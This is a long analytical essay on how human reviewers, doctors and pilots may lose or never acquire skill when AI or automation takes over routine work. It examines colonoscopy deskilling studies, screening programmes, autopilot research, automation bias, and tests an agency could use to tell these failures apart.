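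The figure for a year has much weaker evidence behind it than it seems to. Half of the data points came from gaps of a week or less, and only 2%, or about four, came from gaps of more than a year. The cognitive tasks included memorising nonsense syllables. Wang's 2010 dissertation, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, covered only the kinds of skills that employers teach. It found a smaller average loss, of 0.38, and no clear tendency for the loss to grow with longer gaps, but none of its gaps exceeded 180 days.

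*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger meta-analysis, has since covered longer gaps in practice. It pooled 1,344 results and estimated that people who stop practising lose half of the accuracy they gained from training in about six and a half months. But it includes only skills that involve movement, such as typing or inserting a breathing tube, so it doesn't cover Brandt's work.

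Two other differences make these numbers an unreliable forecast for Brandt. Many participants in such studies had only recently learned the task, whereas she did it for years. She also still reviews contested refusals, and even occasional practice may slow the loss of skill.

Relearning a lost skill is also easier than learning it the first time. In some of the earliest experiments, which Tatel describes, researchers taught themselves to type or juggle, stopped, and tried again later. One returned to the typewriter after 25 years and again after 50. Their skills had declined, but relearning took less time than learning had. If the agency ever needs its old officials back, a refresher course might be enough for Brandt, but not for Keogh, who never learned the skill.

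### What AI triage does to the caseload

Reviewers can also perform worse without losing any skill, because the mix of cases has changed. If officials check every automated decision before it goes out, and the system gets one in a hundred wrong, they are looking for something rare, and people often miss rare things. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the original experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, participants missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% of trials did.

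Searchers miss more targets mostly because they want more evidence before they say yes. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such tasks, separates that threshold from a person's ability to tell targets from everything else. Ability, written d′, equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a distance along a bell curve. If the searchers who missed 7% of targets also raised false alarms on 7% of the empty trials, their d′ would be about 2.95. If they later missed 30% with the same d′, their false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8%.

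That is roughly what happens. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in the threshold (1.8 standard deviations) and no reliable change in ability. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so the true shift may be smaller. Radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliable advantage over novices, which suggests that Brandt's experience would not protect her.

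Feedback made the shift larger. People who are told after every trial whether they were right mostly learn that there was nothing to find. But according to Kahneman and Klein, people need the same quick feedback to build skill, so an agency would have to give its trainees feedback on a mix of cases that contains plenty of errors.

Remedies have a poor record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, and only one helped. That remedy, short bursts in which targets were common, with feedback, also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images with known cancers did not improve detection over having two people read each image.

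An agency may still be better off when errors are rarer. If Wolfe's rates applied to 1,000 automated decisions, officials would miss 35 errors when the system got half the decisions wrong, and only three when it got 1% wrong. But a review right belongs to the person affected by the decision, and for someone affected by one of the ten errors at the 1% rate, the chance that a checker catches it is 70%, down from 93% when half the decisions were wrong.

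Applying these experiments to benefits work is partly guesswork, since finding a weapon in a bag is not much like judging a claim. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback and, as one category became rarer, stretched it to include more. Judging whether a refusal was reasonable is closer to sorting than to searching, and officials get little feedback, so those who check a very accurate system might start to see errors where there are none.

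Keogh's caseload differs because he sees only contested refusals. Suppose the system refuses 4,000 of 10,000 claims, 400 of them wrongly, and 600 people ask for a review, 240 of whom were wrongly refused. Two in five of his files then contain an error, so he sees errors often. His difficulty is that he doesn't see the other 9,400 claims. Some agencies may instead let the machine decide the easy claims and send the unusual ones to officials. Those officials would at least decide cases from scratch, but they would rarely see a normal case. That would make it hard for them to notice when a case is abnormal, which Kahneman and Klein count as a mark of real expertise.

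### Four failures that look alike

When an agency finds that its reviewers are missing errors, any of four problems could be the cause. Mitchell and colleagues treat several of these as parts of a single decline in the overseer. But the problems need different remedies, and an agency that picks the wrong remedy will waste its money.

| Problem | What a test would show | What should help |
|---|---|---|
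| Skill decay | With the AI off, the person scores worse than they once did, even when trying hard | Regular unaided cases and refresher training |
| Failure to acquire skill | With the AI off, the person scores badly and always has, even when trying hard | Deciding cases from scratch under supervision, with feedback |
| Automation bias | The person scores well with the AI off, but worse when it shows a wrong answer | Deciding before seeing the AI's answer |
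| Reduced effort when the AI is off | The person scores badly in ordinary unaided work, but well in an announced test with enough time | Lighter workloads, supervision and a reason to care |

All of these tests need cases with known answers. Gan and Gan propose testing the same people with and without the AI on cases they have not seen before, planting errors where real ones are too rare, and counting false alarms as well as misses. If the tests counted only misses, a reviewer who reversed every refusal would appear to have perfect judgment. Counting both would also show whether a rise in misses came from lost ability or only from a stricter threshold.

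The comparison with the AI off is essential. If Keogh accepts a planted refusal, of the kind the Dutch data protection authority suggests, he may have deferred to the machine or he may not have known better. Only having him review the same kind of file without the machine's answer can distinguish the two, and the remedy depends on which it was. Gan and Gan cite research showing that automation bias affects experts too, and that neither training nor instructions have prevented it. The Austrian court required an organisation to train its staff against uncritical acceptance, but this research suggests that such training may not work by itself.

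An agency needs earlier test scores to tell whether its staff have lost the ability to judge cases or never learned it. If it didn't test them before it switched the system on, it can only compare them with colleagues who trained the old way, as long as some still work there.

Reduced effort is an easily overlooked explanation for worse performance without AI. Officials who are used to the system catching things may look less carefully when it is down, even if they could still do the work. Gan and Gan make this point about a colonoscopy study in which doctors found fewer growths without AI after they had begun using it routinely. The study could not by itself separate lost skill from reduced effort or a different mix of patients. Low effort is also not necessarily laziness. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60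 people and attributed most missed rare targets to drifting attention.

The problems will overlap. An official who has lost some skill has good reason to rely on the machine, and relying on it gives the official less practice. The tests can still show which problem is largest.

These tests would be expensive to run. Someone would have to watch the participants, because 35% of the people told to work without AI in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot used it anyway. Gan and Gan calculate that testing one person on 100 cases with errors and 100 without would measure their d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. At forty minutes a file, that test would take Keogh more than three working weeks and could still miss a modest decline. An agency would have to pool results from many reviewers, so it would learn about its workforce but little about Keogh. It would also need people who could determine the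 right answer to each test case. For disability claims, those are officials like Brandt, so the agency should write its tests before they retire.

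## What has happened to doctors' unaided judgment?

Doctors who perform colonoscopies are much easier to test without AI than benefits reviewers are. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Clinics track each doctor's adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, because higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. Many clinics now use AI that marks suspicious tissue on the screen. When the AI is off, the detection rate measures the doctor's unaided performance.

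The measure doesn't count the growths a doctor missed, so a fall can mean either that the doctor got worse or that the patients had fewer growths. Much of the dispute about AI and doctors' skill comes from that ambiguity.

### The Polish decline

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from a study of 19 doctors at four centres in Poland, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. The centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 as part of a trial in which it came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared unaided examinations from roughly three months before the AI arrived with those from three months after, excluding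 each centre's first 100 colonoscopies once it was in use.

The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided examinations before they began using AI (226 of 795) and in 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). The drop of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients. If the doctors really got worse, they missed adenomas in about 39 patients that they would previously have found.

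*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and diagnosis, found only this direct evidence on lost skill. By then, though, a Japanese and a Norwegian study had looked for the same loss and not found it.

### What else changed that winter

The Polish study had no comparison group of centres that carried on without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. One large change was that Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres gave the freed appointments to people waiting for diagnostic examinations. Diagnostic examinations rose from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, and about half of the later examinations used AI.

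Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that the extra work could have tired or hurried the doctors. That is possible, but the study counted only diagnostic examinations, and their number rose mainly because screening had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less. A more likely problem is that people from the waiting list differed from the earlier patients. The records lack a reason for the examination for 37% of all the patients, so nobody can check this properly.

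The differences that the study recorded between the two groups explain little of the drop in the detection rate. The later group had more men, and men have more adenomas, so this should have raised the rate by about half a percentage point. The later patients were also slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62. Doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and in 15% of younger ones. Even if the share of patients aged 60 or over had fallen by ten percentage points, the detection rate would have dropped by only about two points.

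With the AI on, these doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had managed alone in the autumn. If they had only come to rely on the AI, they should have done at least as well with it as they had before. The lower rate suggests that something besides reliance had changed, perhaps the patients. However, the gap is small enough to be chance, and the AI may not have helped much. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without, but Zhou's own clinic found no significant difference when it tried such a system.

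Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that doctors in those trials may already have become worse at working alone, which would make the AI look more helpful than it is. Zhou replies that this depends on whether the doctors in the comparison group had been using AI, which varies by trial.

The decline was also uneven. The detection rate of the five women among the 19 doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could easily be chance. The women's examinations account for about two-thirds of the shortfall in detections. The rate also fell most at the two centres where it had started highest. Unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even if nobody's ability changes, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could explain the large drops at those centres.

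Critics also point to advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer. Doctors found 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after, and they found cancer in six patients before and eight after. Margondai and colleagues report the objection that these figures are hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But advanced adenomas tend to be large, and a doctor losing skill would probably miss the small ones first. The stable figures are better evidence that patients had not yet come to much harm than that doctors had kept their skill.

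### Lost skill or lost attention

Even if the drop is real, skill decay does not easily explain it, because the doctors still did 648 unaided examinations in the later period, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Three months is also a short time to lose an ability built over 28 years.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they decide without it. They do not blame lack of practice. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was on, and a mammography study in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support. Of the four kinds of failure, this is closer to reduced effort than to lost skill. Their study had no record of how long each doctor spent searching while withdrawing the camera, which would have helped to tell the two apart.

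The letters that followed mostly accepted the drop and argued about what it meant. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "skill reallocation" in a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and attend to others, such as exposing more of the bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The idea is plausible, but the Polish study did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else.

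Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, whose letter appeared alongside it, are more pessimistic. They think doctors with AI may start looking for the AI's marks instead of for growths. They are especially concerned about flat growths called sessile serrated lesions, which are harder to see and which the Polish detection rate did not count. In their reply, the Polish researchers agreed that the effect might be larger for these lesions, and said their own work generated a hypothesis but did not settle it.

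Benefits officials could fall into a similar habit, but an agency could correct it far more quickly than it could rebuild lost knowledge.

### Three years at a Japanese centre

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers then matched patients with similar characteristics, leaving 2,356 in each group. They tracked detection with a cumulative sum, a running total of the differences between each result and an expected rate. Its slope shows whether a doctor is improving or getting worse.

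Doctors' unaided detection of adenomas did not decline over three years. It improved among those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and did not change significantly among those who had started below 25%. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not reduce doctors' skill. It also acknowledged that the study covered a single centre, included no beginners and had developers of the AI system on its team. The editorial contrasted the result with a drop among doctors in Poland. It described that drop as worst among less experienced doctors, but all the Polish doctors were experienced.

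Doctors may improve over three years without AI, and the study had no group that never used AI for comparison, so it does not establish whether AI caused the improvement. Ordinary learning could also have offset a small loss of skill.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East noted a more troubling result in the study's supplementary data. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without AI and only 16 in the rooms with it. Henry and East suggested that the AI might draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. In the *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answered that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about 20 millimetres across. AI is unlikely to make a doctor miss a cancer that large, so the patients in the two groups probably differed in a way the matching had not accounted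 for.

The reply is persuasive about the cancers, but it weakens any comparison between the two kinds of room. If matching can leave one group with twice as many cancers, it may leave other differences too. The finding that unaided detection did not decline over time is more reliable, because it depends mainly on following the same doctors.

The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. The Polish study covered a few months during which the screening programme stopped, while the Japanese study covered three years during which doctors could learn. In both, doctors kept working without AI part of the time, depending on the date in Poland and the room in Japan. Even with the AI on, they had to steer the camera, look at the bowel wall and decide whether each mark meant anything. Neither study therefore tests what happens to someone like Keogh, who never makes the first decision.

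### After the AI is gone

A Norwegian trial came closer to measuring lasting loss, because it also tested doctors after taking the AI away. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Mori had also worked on the Polish study, so the trial was not a rival group's attempt to refute it. The trial used a slightly different measure, the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres.

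| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more while the AI was on. Once it was off, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. The less experienced group's apparent lasting gain, from 31.9% to 36.3%, disappeared after the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same, about what chance would produce.

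Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their result and the Polish one can both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using AI altogether, so a bad habit may fade after doctors stop using AI. That would be good news for an agency whose system breaks down for a month. It would help less with a reviewer who uses AI every day and occasionally gets a file without it, because that reviewer is still switching back and forth, as the Polish doctors were.

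The trial makes a large, lasting decline among experienced doctors less likely, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. Their confidence interval is wide enough to include a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish drop. Several of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last stage. That stage came about a year and a half after the first, on average, so they may have gained some skill from ordinary practice while losing some from using the AI.

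### Doctors who learned with AI

The Norwegian doctors had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before using the AI. People who train with it from the beginning are closer to Keogh, and the little evidence about them is mostly encouraging.

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three Polish doctors who had trained with AI to three who had trained without it. Each had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies in training. In each doctor's first 1,000 examinations without AI, the AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the other group in 30.3%. The AI-trained group also found more of the flat lesions that worried Levartovsky and Kopylov, in 12.5% of patients against 7.1%.

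These figures are less reliable than one would expect from six thousand patients, because the study compares two groups of only three doctors each, and the doctors were not randomly assigned to their training. One gifted or careful doctor in the AI group could account for much of the difference. Still, the result goes against the simple prediction that people who learn with AI will be worse without it.

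This may be because the AI marks a spot but leaves the trainee to examine it and decide what it is, with a supervisor there to correct mistakes. This happens several times per patient, which is close to the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein call for. The AI-trained doctors also seem to have searched for about a minute longer, although the study lacked search times for 38% of examinations. Keogh gets no such practice because his system gives him a finished decision.

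Short courses with AI have done no obvious harm either. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes an experiment in which 12 trainee radiologists learned to classify breast ultrasound images by themselves, with computer help or from an expert. The average score was 38 points after learning alone, 52 with computer help and 54 with an expert. *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students* found that students who practised reading X-rays with AI were about as accurate without it as students who had trained conventionally. However, the dental students had already taken a course in reading X-rays, and they spent little time with the AI. These experiments test AI as a teaching aid, not AI that does the work trainees would have learned on.

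### What clinicians notice themselves

Outside endoscopy, most of the evidence is what clinicians say. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes a radiotherapy department that used AI to draft treatment plans. Staff reported they were getting worse at planning by hand and at checking plans. One doctor wanted help with the "grunt work", but not "at the cost of losing our instincts". In a workshop, the researchers asked a couple of the planning specialists to make a plan from scratch, and considered the result a vivid example of skill fading through disuse.

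This is the closest of the medical cases to a benefits agency, because the AI produces the whole draft and the human approves it. It is also the most weakly measured, because the exercise was informal, there were no scores from before the AI arrived, and people are poor judges of their own decline. Clinicians can be just as confident that AI will help them. Orzeszko and colleagues cite a survey in which 95.5% of endoscopists expected AI to improve their practice, but that expectation is little evidence of how they would perform without it.

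There is even less evidence from other parts of medicine. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who carry out ultrasound scans, says there is no direct evidence of skill loss among them. *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, a study at a Swedish hospital, leaves the extent of any loss in radiology to further research.

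### Fewer readings in Swedish breast screening

In breast screening, AI eliminates some of radiologists' work. Two radiologists normally read every set of images in Sweden's programme. In a trial with 105,934 women, AI scored the images for half of them and sent most of those to a single radiologist, keeping the second reading for the riskiest. Sánchez reports that reading workload fell by 44% and detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. AI-supported reading caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for ordinary double reading, with no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common.

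This is a clear success for the women screened, and anyone arguing that humans should keep practising has to take it into account. If a programme brought back the readings its radiologists no longer do, just to maintain their skills, detection would get worse unless those readings were added to the AI's work.

The trial compared what happened to the women and did not measure how well the radiologists read without AI afterwards, but its figures do show how their practice changes. Double reading takes 2,000 readings per 1,000 women, and a 44% cut leaves about 1,120. Under double reading, the radiologists saw roughly five detected cancers in every 1,000 readings. With AI they saw between six and eleven, depending on how many of the cancers two people read. So they get at least as much practice at recognising cancer per reading, and the rare-target problem eases a little. They mostly lose normal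 images, but they also lose a colleague's independent opinion on the same images, which is one of the few quick checks a radiologist gets.

Those losses could matter when the AI is wrong. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, every group, from the least to the most experienced, classified about 80% correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 19.8% right and the most experienced 45.5%. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a real system's would be, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Even so, the experiment supports part of the case for someone like Brandt. Her experience might make no visible difference for years, then more than double the chance of catching an error. The case is limited, though, because even the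 most experienced radiologists misclassified more than half the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

An AI can also mislead readers by failing to flag a cancer. Ten British screening readers caught 71% of a set of cancers when they read alone, but only 39% of the same cancers when they used an AI that had missed them. The test was small and included an unusually large number of AI errors. It measured automation bias, which affects readers while they are using AI, and does not show whether they had lost any ability.

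### When a virus test took over the first look

Cervical screening went further than any of these programmes, and without AI. For decades, laboratory staff examined cells from every sample under a microscope. Nearly all cervical cancers come from the human papillomavirus (HPV), so Australia in 2017 and England by the end of 2019 switched to testing for the virus first. Staff now examine the cells only if that test is positive. Most samples are negative, so staff never examine the cells in most of them. England concentrated the remaining work in a handful of large laboratories.

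Such a programme must choose between keeping fewer readers and giving each reader less practice. Suppose a region takes 100,000 samples a year and one in eight tests positive, so the number of slides to read falls from 100,000 to 12,500. Suppose also that the programme has a practice floor, a minimum workload for staying qualified, of 3,000 slides a year. The region could once keep 33 readers in practice, and now it can keep four. If it kept all 33, each would read fewer than 400 slides a year. Merging laboratories gives the remaining readers enough work, but there are still too few slides to keep the other 29 in practice.

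The mix of slides changes as well. Every slide now comes from someone with the virus, so readers see many more abnormal cells. This resembles Keogh's caseload of contested refusals. But cervical readers still examine the cells and reach a verdict that the virus test did not supply. A newcomer can therefore learn the job from the remaining slides, as long as one of the large laboratories has a vacancy.

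## What did aviation learn when autopilots took over routine flying?

The longest of the medical studies followed doctors for three years, whereas airline pilots have worked with autopilots for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported on how crews and automation work together as early as 1996. Pilots are also easy to test, because a researcher can switch off the automation in a simulator and measure how far each pilot strays from the assigned path.

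### What the automation leaves to the pilots

Before departure, the pilots enter the route in a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and directs it from one waypoint to the next. An autopilot moves the controls and an autothrottle sets the engine power. When a pilot flies by hand, a flight director on the instrument display shows which way to steer. Another system detects failures and recommends how to respond to many of them. US pilots normally have to fly the first 500 feet of the climb themselves, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit of the FAA by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. After that, the automation can fly until the aircraft lands.

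The pilots' remaining work is mostly checking. When the computer works out where to begin the descent, they should do a rough calculation of their own, and when it turns the plane onto a new course, they should look at the chart. Pilots who make these checks keep practising some of the judgment that manual flying needs, which they would not do by only watching. Brandt might get similar practice if she made up her own mind about each claim before looking at the system's answer.

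### Steady hands, weaker navigation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots who had flown almost 18,000 hours on average. The pilots flew simulated arrivals, approaches and missed approaches, in which they broke off the landing and climbed away. The researchers varied how much automation was on. Their copilot carried out the pilots' routine requests but offered no advice.

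The pilots' manual flying skills had held up fairly well. During arrivals with the autopilot and flight director both off, they strayed off course in one of 48 opportunities and left their assigned altitude by more than 300 feet in five. With full automation, they never strayed off course and missed their altitude once, a difference small enough to be chance. Yet only two of the 16 pilots ever practised flying with both systems off.

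The researchers then took away the flight management computer and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons, which none of them had done recently. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. They struggled to keep track of where they were and what came next. Four pilots read out an altitude from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, three went below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one pilot made no errors.

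Finally, the researchers introduced three instrument faults and secretly disabled the system that would have warned of them.

| Hidden fault | Noticed something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Strayed from the assigned path, or neared a stall | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Heading indicator skewed | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

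Almost all the pilots noticed every fault, but many took too long to identify it or never did. Five pilots never looked at a correct altimeter elsewhere in the cockpit, and all five left their altitude. Keogh made a similar mistake when he saw the steroid entries and went no further. Pilots who said they sometimes practised such faults in refresher training did no better, perhaps because the training repeats a few familiar failures.

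About every two minutes, except during the faults, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the computer's work lose the ability to do it themselves. But a daydreaming pilot may also make mistakes because of inattention that day, without having lost any skill. With 16 pilots, the true correlation could be from about 0.1 to 0.8.

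A larger limitation is that nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, and there was no comparison group of pilots who still navigated by beacon. The study shows that the pilots' thinking skills were weak without the automation, but not how much of that weakness was skill decay.

The crash of Air France flight 447 raises the same difficulty. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the probes that measure the Airbus A330's airspeed, and the flight control system rejected the unreliable data, as the Flight Safety Foundation recounts. The autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting. The two copilots realised they had lost their speed readings, but the aircraft climbed, stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. In DW's *Pilot error, sensors blamed* (2012), the chief French investigator says the copilots never understood they were in a stall.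 The investigators blamed faulty sensors and inadequate training, finding that neither copilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there. This suggests that the copilots never acquired these skills, and is not evidence that they lost them through using the autopilot. In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that a lower court had cleared them in 2023 because it saw no indisputable causal link between their errors and the crash. The appeals court counted inadequate pilot training among the known risks they should have addressed sooner, according to Airways' *Air France Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*.

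### Last month's flying and a career's flying

Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from one airline for *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, the thesis behind a frequently cited 2010 paper. Each pilot flew a simulated approach in a crosswind with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle, then had to abandon the landing. An examiner judged that 22% of them handled the aircraft tolerably but less well than the airline wanted, though none had failed the licence check they took just beforehand.

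The pilots' total experience ranged from 500 to 17,900 hours and had no significant relationship with any measure of their flying. They had flown an average of only three approaches by hand in the past month, but those who had flown more held their airspeed more steadily. This correlation was significant, at 0.44 among the 46 pilots in that analysis, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how steadily they held airspeed.

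Ebbatson concludes that recent practice matters more than long-term experience of manual flying, but the statistical comparison is biased towards recent practice. For the same number of pilots, a correlation of 0.38 has a p-value (the probability of seeing one that strong by chance) of 0.005 in the results for recent practice and 0.010 in the results for hours on older, less automated aircraft. The results for recent practice evidently came from a more lenient, one-sided test. With the stricter test for both, recent practice is linked to five of the roughly 70 measures instead of 12, and hours on older aircraft to six. Recent practice is still linked to airspeed control, and poor airspeed control has contributed to many accidents. Early years of manual flying also seem to have affected how pilots moved the controls, though not how accurately they kept to the flight path.

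A larger study gives firmer evidence that recent practice matters. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand, without a flight director. Half flew short-haul routes and landed 16 or 17 times a month. The other half flew long-haul and landed two or three times. The long-haul pilots followed the approach path less accurately. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience, experience on the aircraft type or time since flight school. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as fatigue or the aircraft they fly, so practice may not explain the whole gap. But *Stirring the Pot*, a later paper by Haslbeck and Hoermann, reports that recent practice was related to skill especially among long-haul pilots. That would fit with the first few landings each month helping most.

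If judging claims works like flying an approach, Brandt's skill might therefore depend less on the several thousand claims she has decided over her career than on how many she decided last month. A senior reviewer who no longer decides ordinary claims could need practice as much as a junior one.

Pilots' own accounts are a poor substitute for a test. In Ebbatson's sample, 77% thought that automated aircraft had weakened their manual flying. But Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, found that pilots could be well below standard even when they reported regular practice. Thirty airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres on instruments alone. They needed a 4 on a five-point scale, but their averages ranged from 3.2 for takeoffs to 2.4 for holding patterns. Yet 80% said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. They may have overstated how often they did, or they may usually have flown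 with the flight director's help. Casner and colleagues think that kind of practice is probably not enough to keep instrument skills sharp.

### Regulators ask for practice but struggle to count it

In January 2013, the FAA sent airlines a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, after an analysis of flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors. The alert warned that continuous use of automation could weaken a pilot's ability to recover the aircraft quickly, and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when workload was low. Later that year, a joint government and industry working group linked an increase in handling errors to gaps in pilots' knowledge and skills. It recommended that the FAA develop standards or guidance for maintaining manual skills, including opportunities to practise them.

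In November 2013, the FAA also adopted a binding rule requiring simulator training in hand-flown arrivals and departures, stall recovery, and flying without reliable airspeed readings, the problem that began the flight 447 emergency. Airlines had until 2019 to comply.

The 2016 audit found that the FAA could not tell whether all this had led pilots to fly by hand more often. Senior officials estimated that automation flew 90% of the time but had no industry-wide analysis to confirm it. Of the nine airlines the auditors visited, only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two others discouraged flying by hand in normal conditions. One of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, which its managers said its pilots rarely or never encountered. One pilot who carried out evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots switched on the autopilot as soon as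 they could during a test, to avoid mistakes. Such tests could miss poor hand-flying skills.

The auditors recommended standards for judging whether pilots got enough training in manual flying. The FAA agreed and cited its new rule, but the auditors replied that the agency had not shown how the rule would give pilots enough practice, and they left the recommendation open.

In a second alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), the FAA urged airlines to let pilots fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, at least periodically, and entire flights where feasible. But it told them to avoid quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supported them. Existing studies show that recent practice matters, but not how much is enough. US rules require three takeoffs and landings every 90 days, as Gan and Gan note, but these are a small part of flying.

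Since then, regulators have mostly added guidance. The FAA published a circular on managing the flight path in 2022. Europe's regulator, EASA, prefers more caution about extensive manual flying on passenger flights. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) reports that some European airlines require full automation except during takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA recommends that airlines find suitable opportunities for practice, but this is voluntary, and EASA did not think the problem warranted a binding safety directive.

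Airlines still have trouble measuring manual skill. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of just over 20 airlines, 30% of which said they knew little about how well their pilots flew by hand. All the European airlines said they knew, but Sunjoo Advani, who presented the results, doubted some of their answers. The survey is small and was run by people who campaign for more manual flying, so it cannot show how widespread the problem is.

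Airlines routinely monitor flight data for deviations, and some pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear that an unsteady approach will make them look bad. A benefits agency could easily record how many claims each official decides without the machine. But if managers also used those claims to rank officials by error rate, officials might likewise avoid taking them.

### How far the comparison with case review holds

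A pilot whose autopilot disconnects may have seconds to react, while Keogh can spend forty minutes on a file, sleep on it and consult a colleague. We can therefore learn little about reviewers from findings about how precisely pilots steer, which is the skill the two larger studies measured, with 66 and 126 pilots. Thinking skills are much closer to a reviewer's work, but the evidence on them comes mainly from Casner's study of 16 pilots.

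Those 16 pilots also failed at tasks that didn't require speed. The ones who missed a descent or flew the wrong heading had the chart in front of them and could have planned ahead. Extra time would therefore not be enough for a reviewer like Keogh, who doesn't know what to look for.

Pilots also usually know when they have to take over, because the autopilot disconnects or they switch it off, whereas a wrong refusal looks to a reviewer like any other refusal. The closest cockpit equivalent is Casner's lagging altimeter with its warning disabled, though the reviewer of a contested refusal at least has the claimant's objection.

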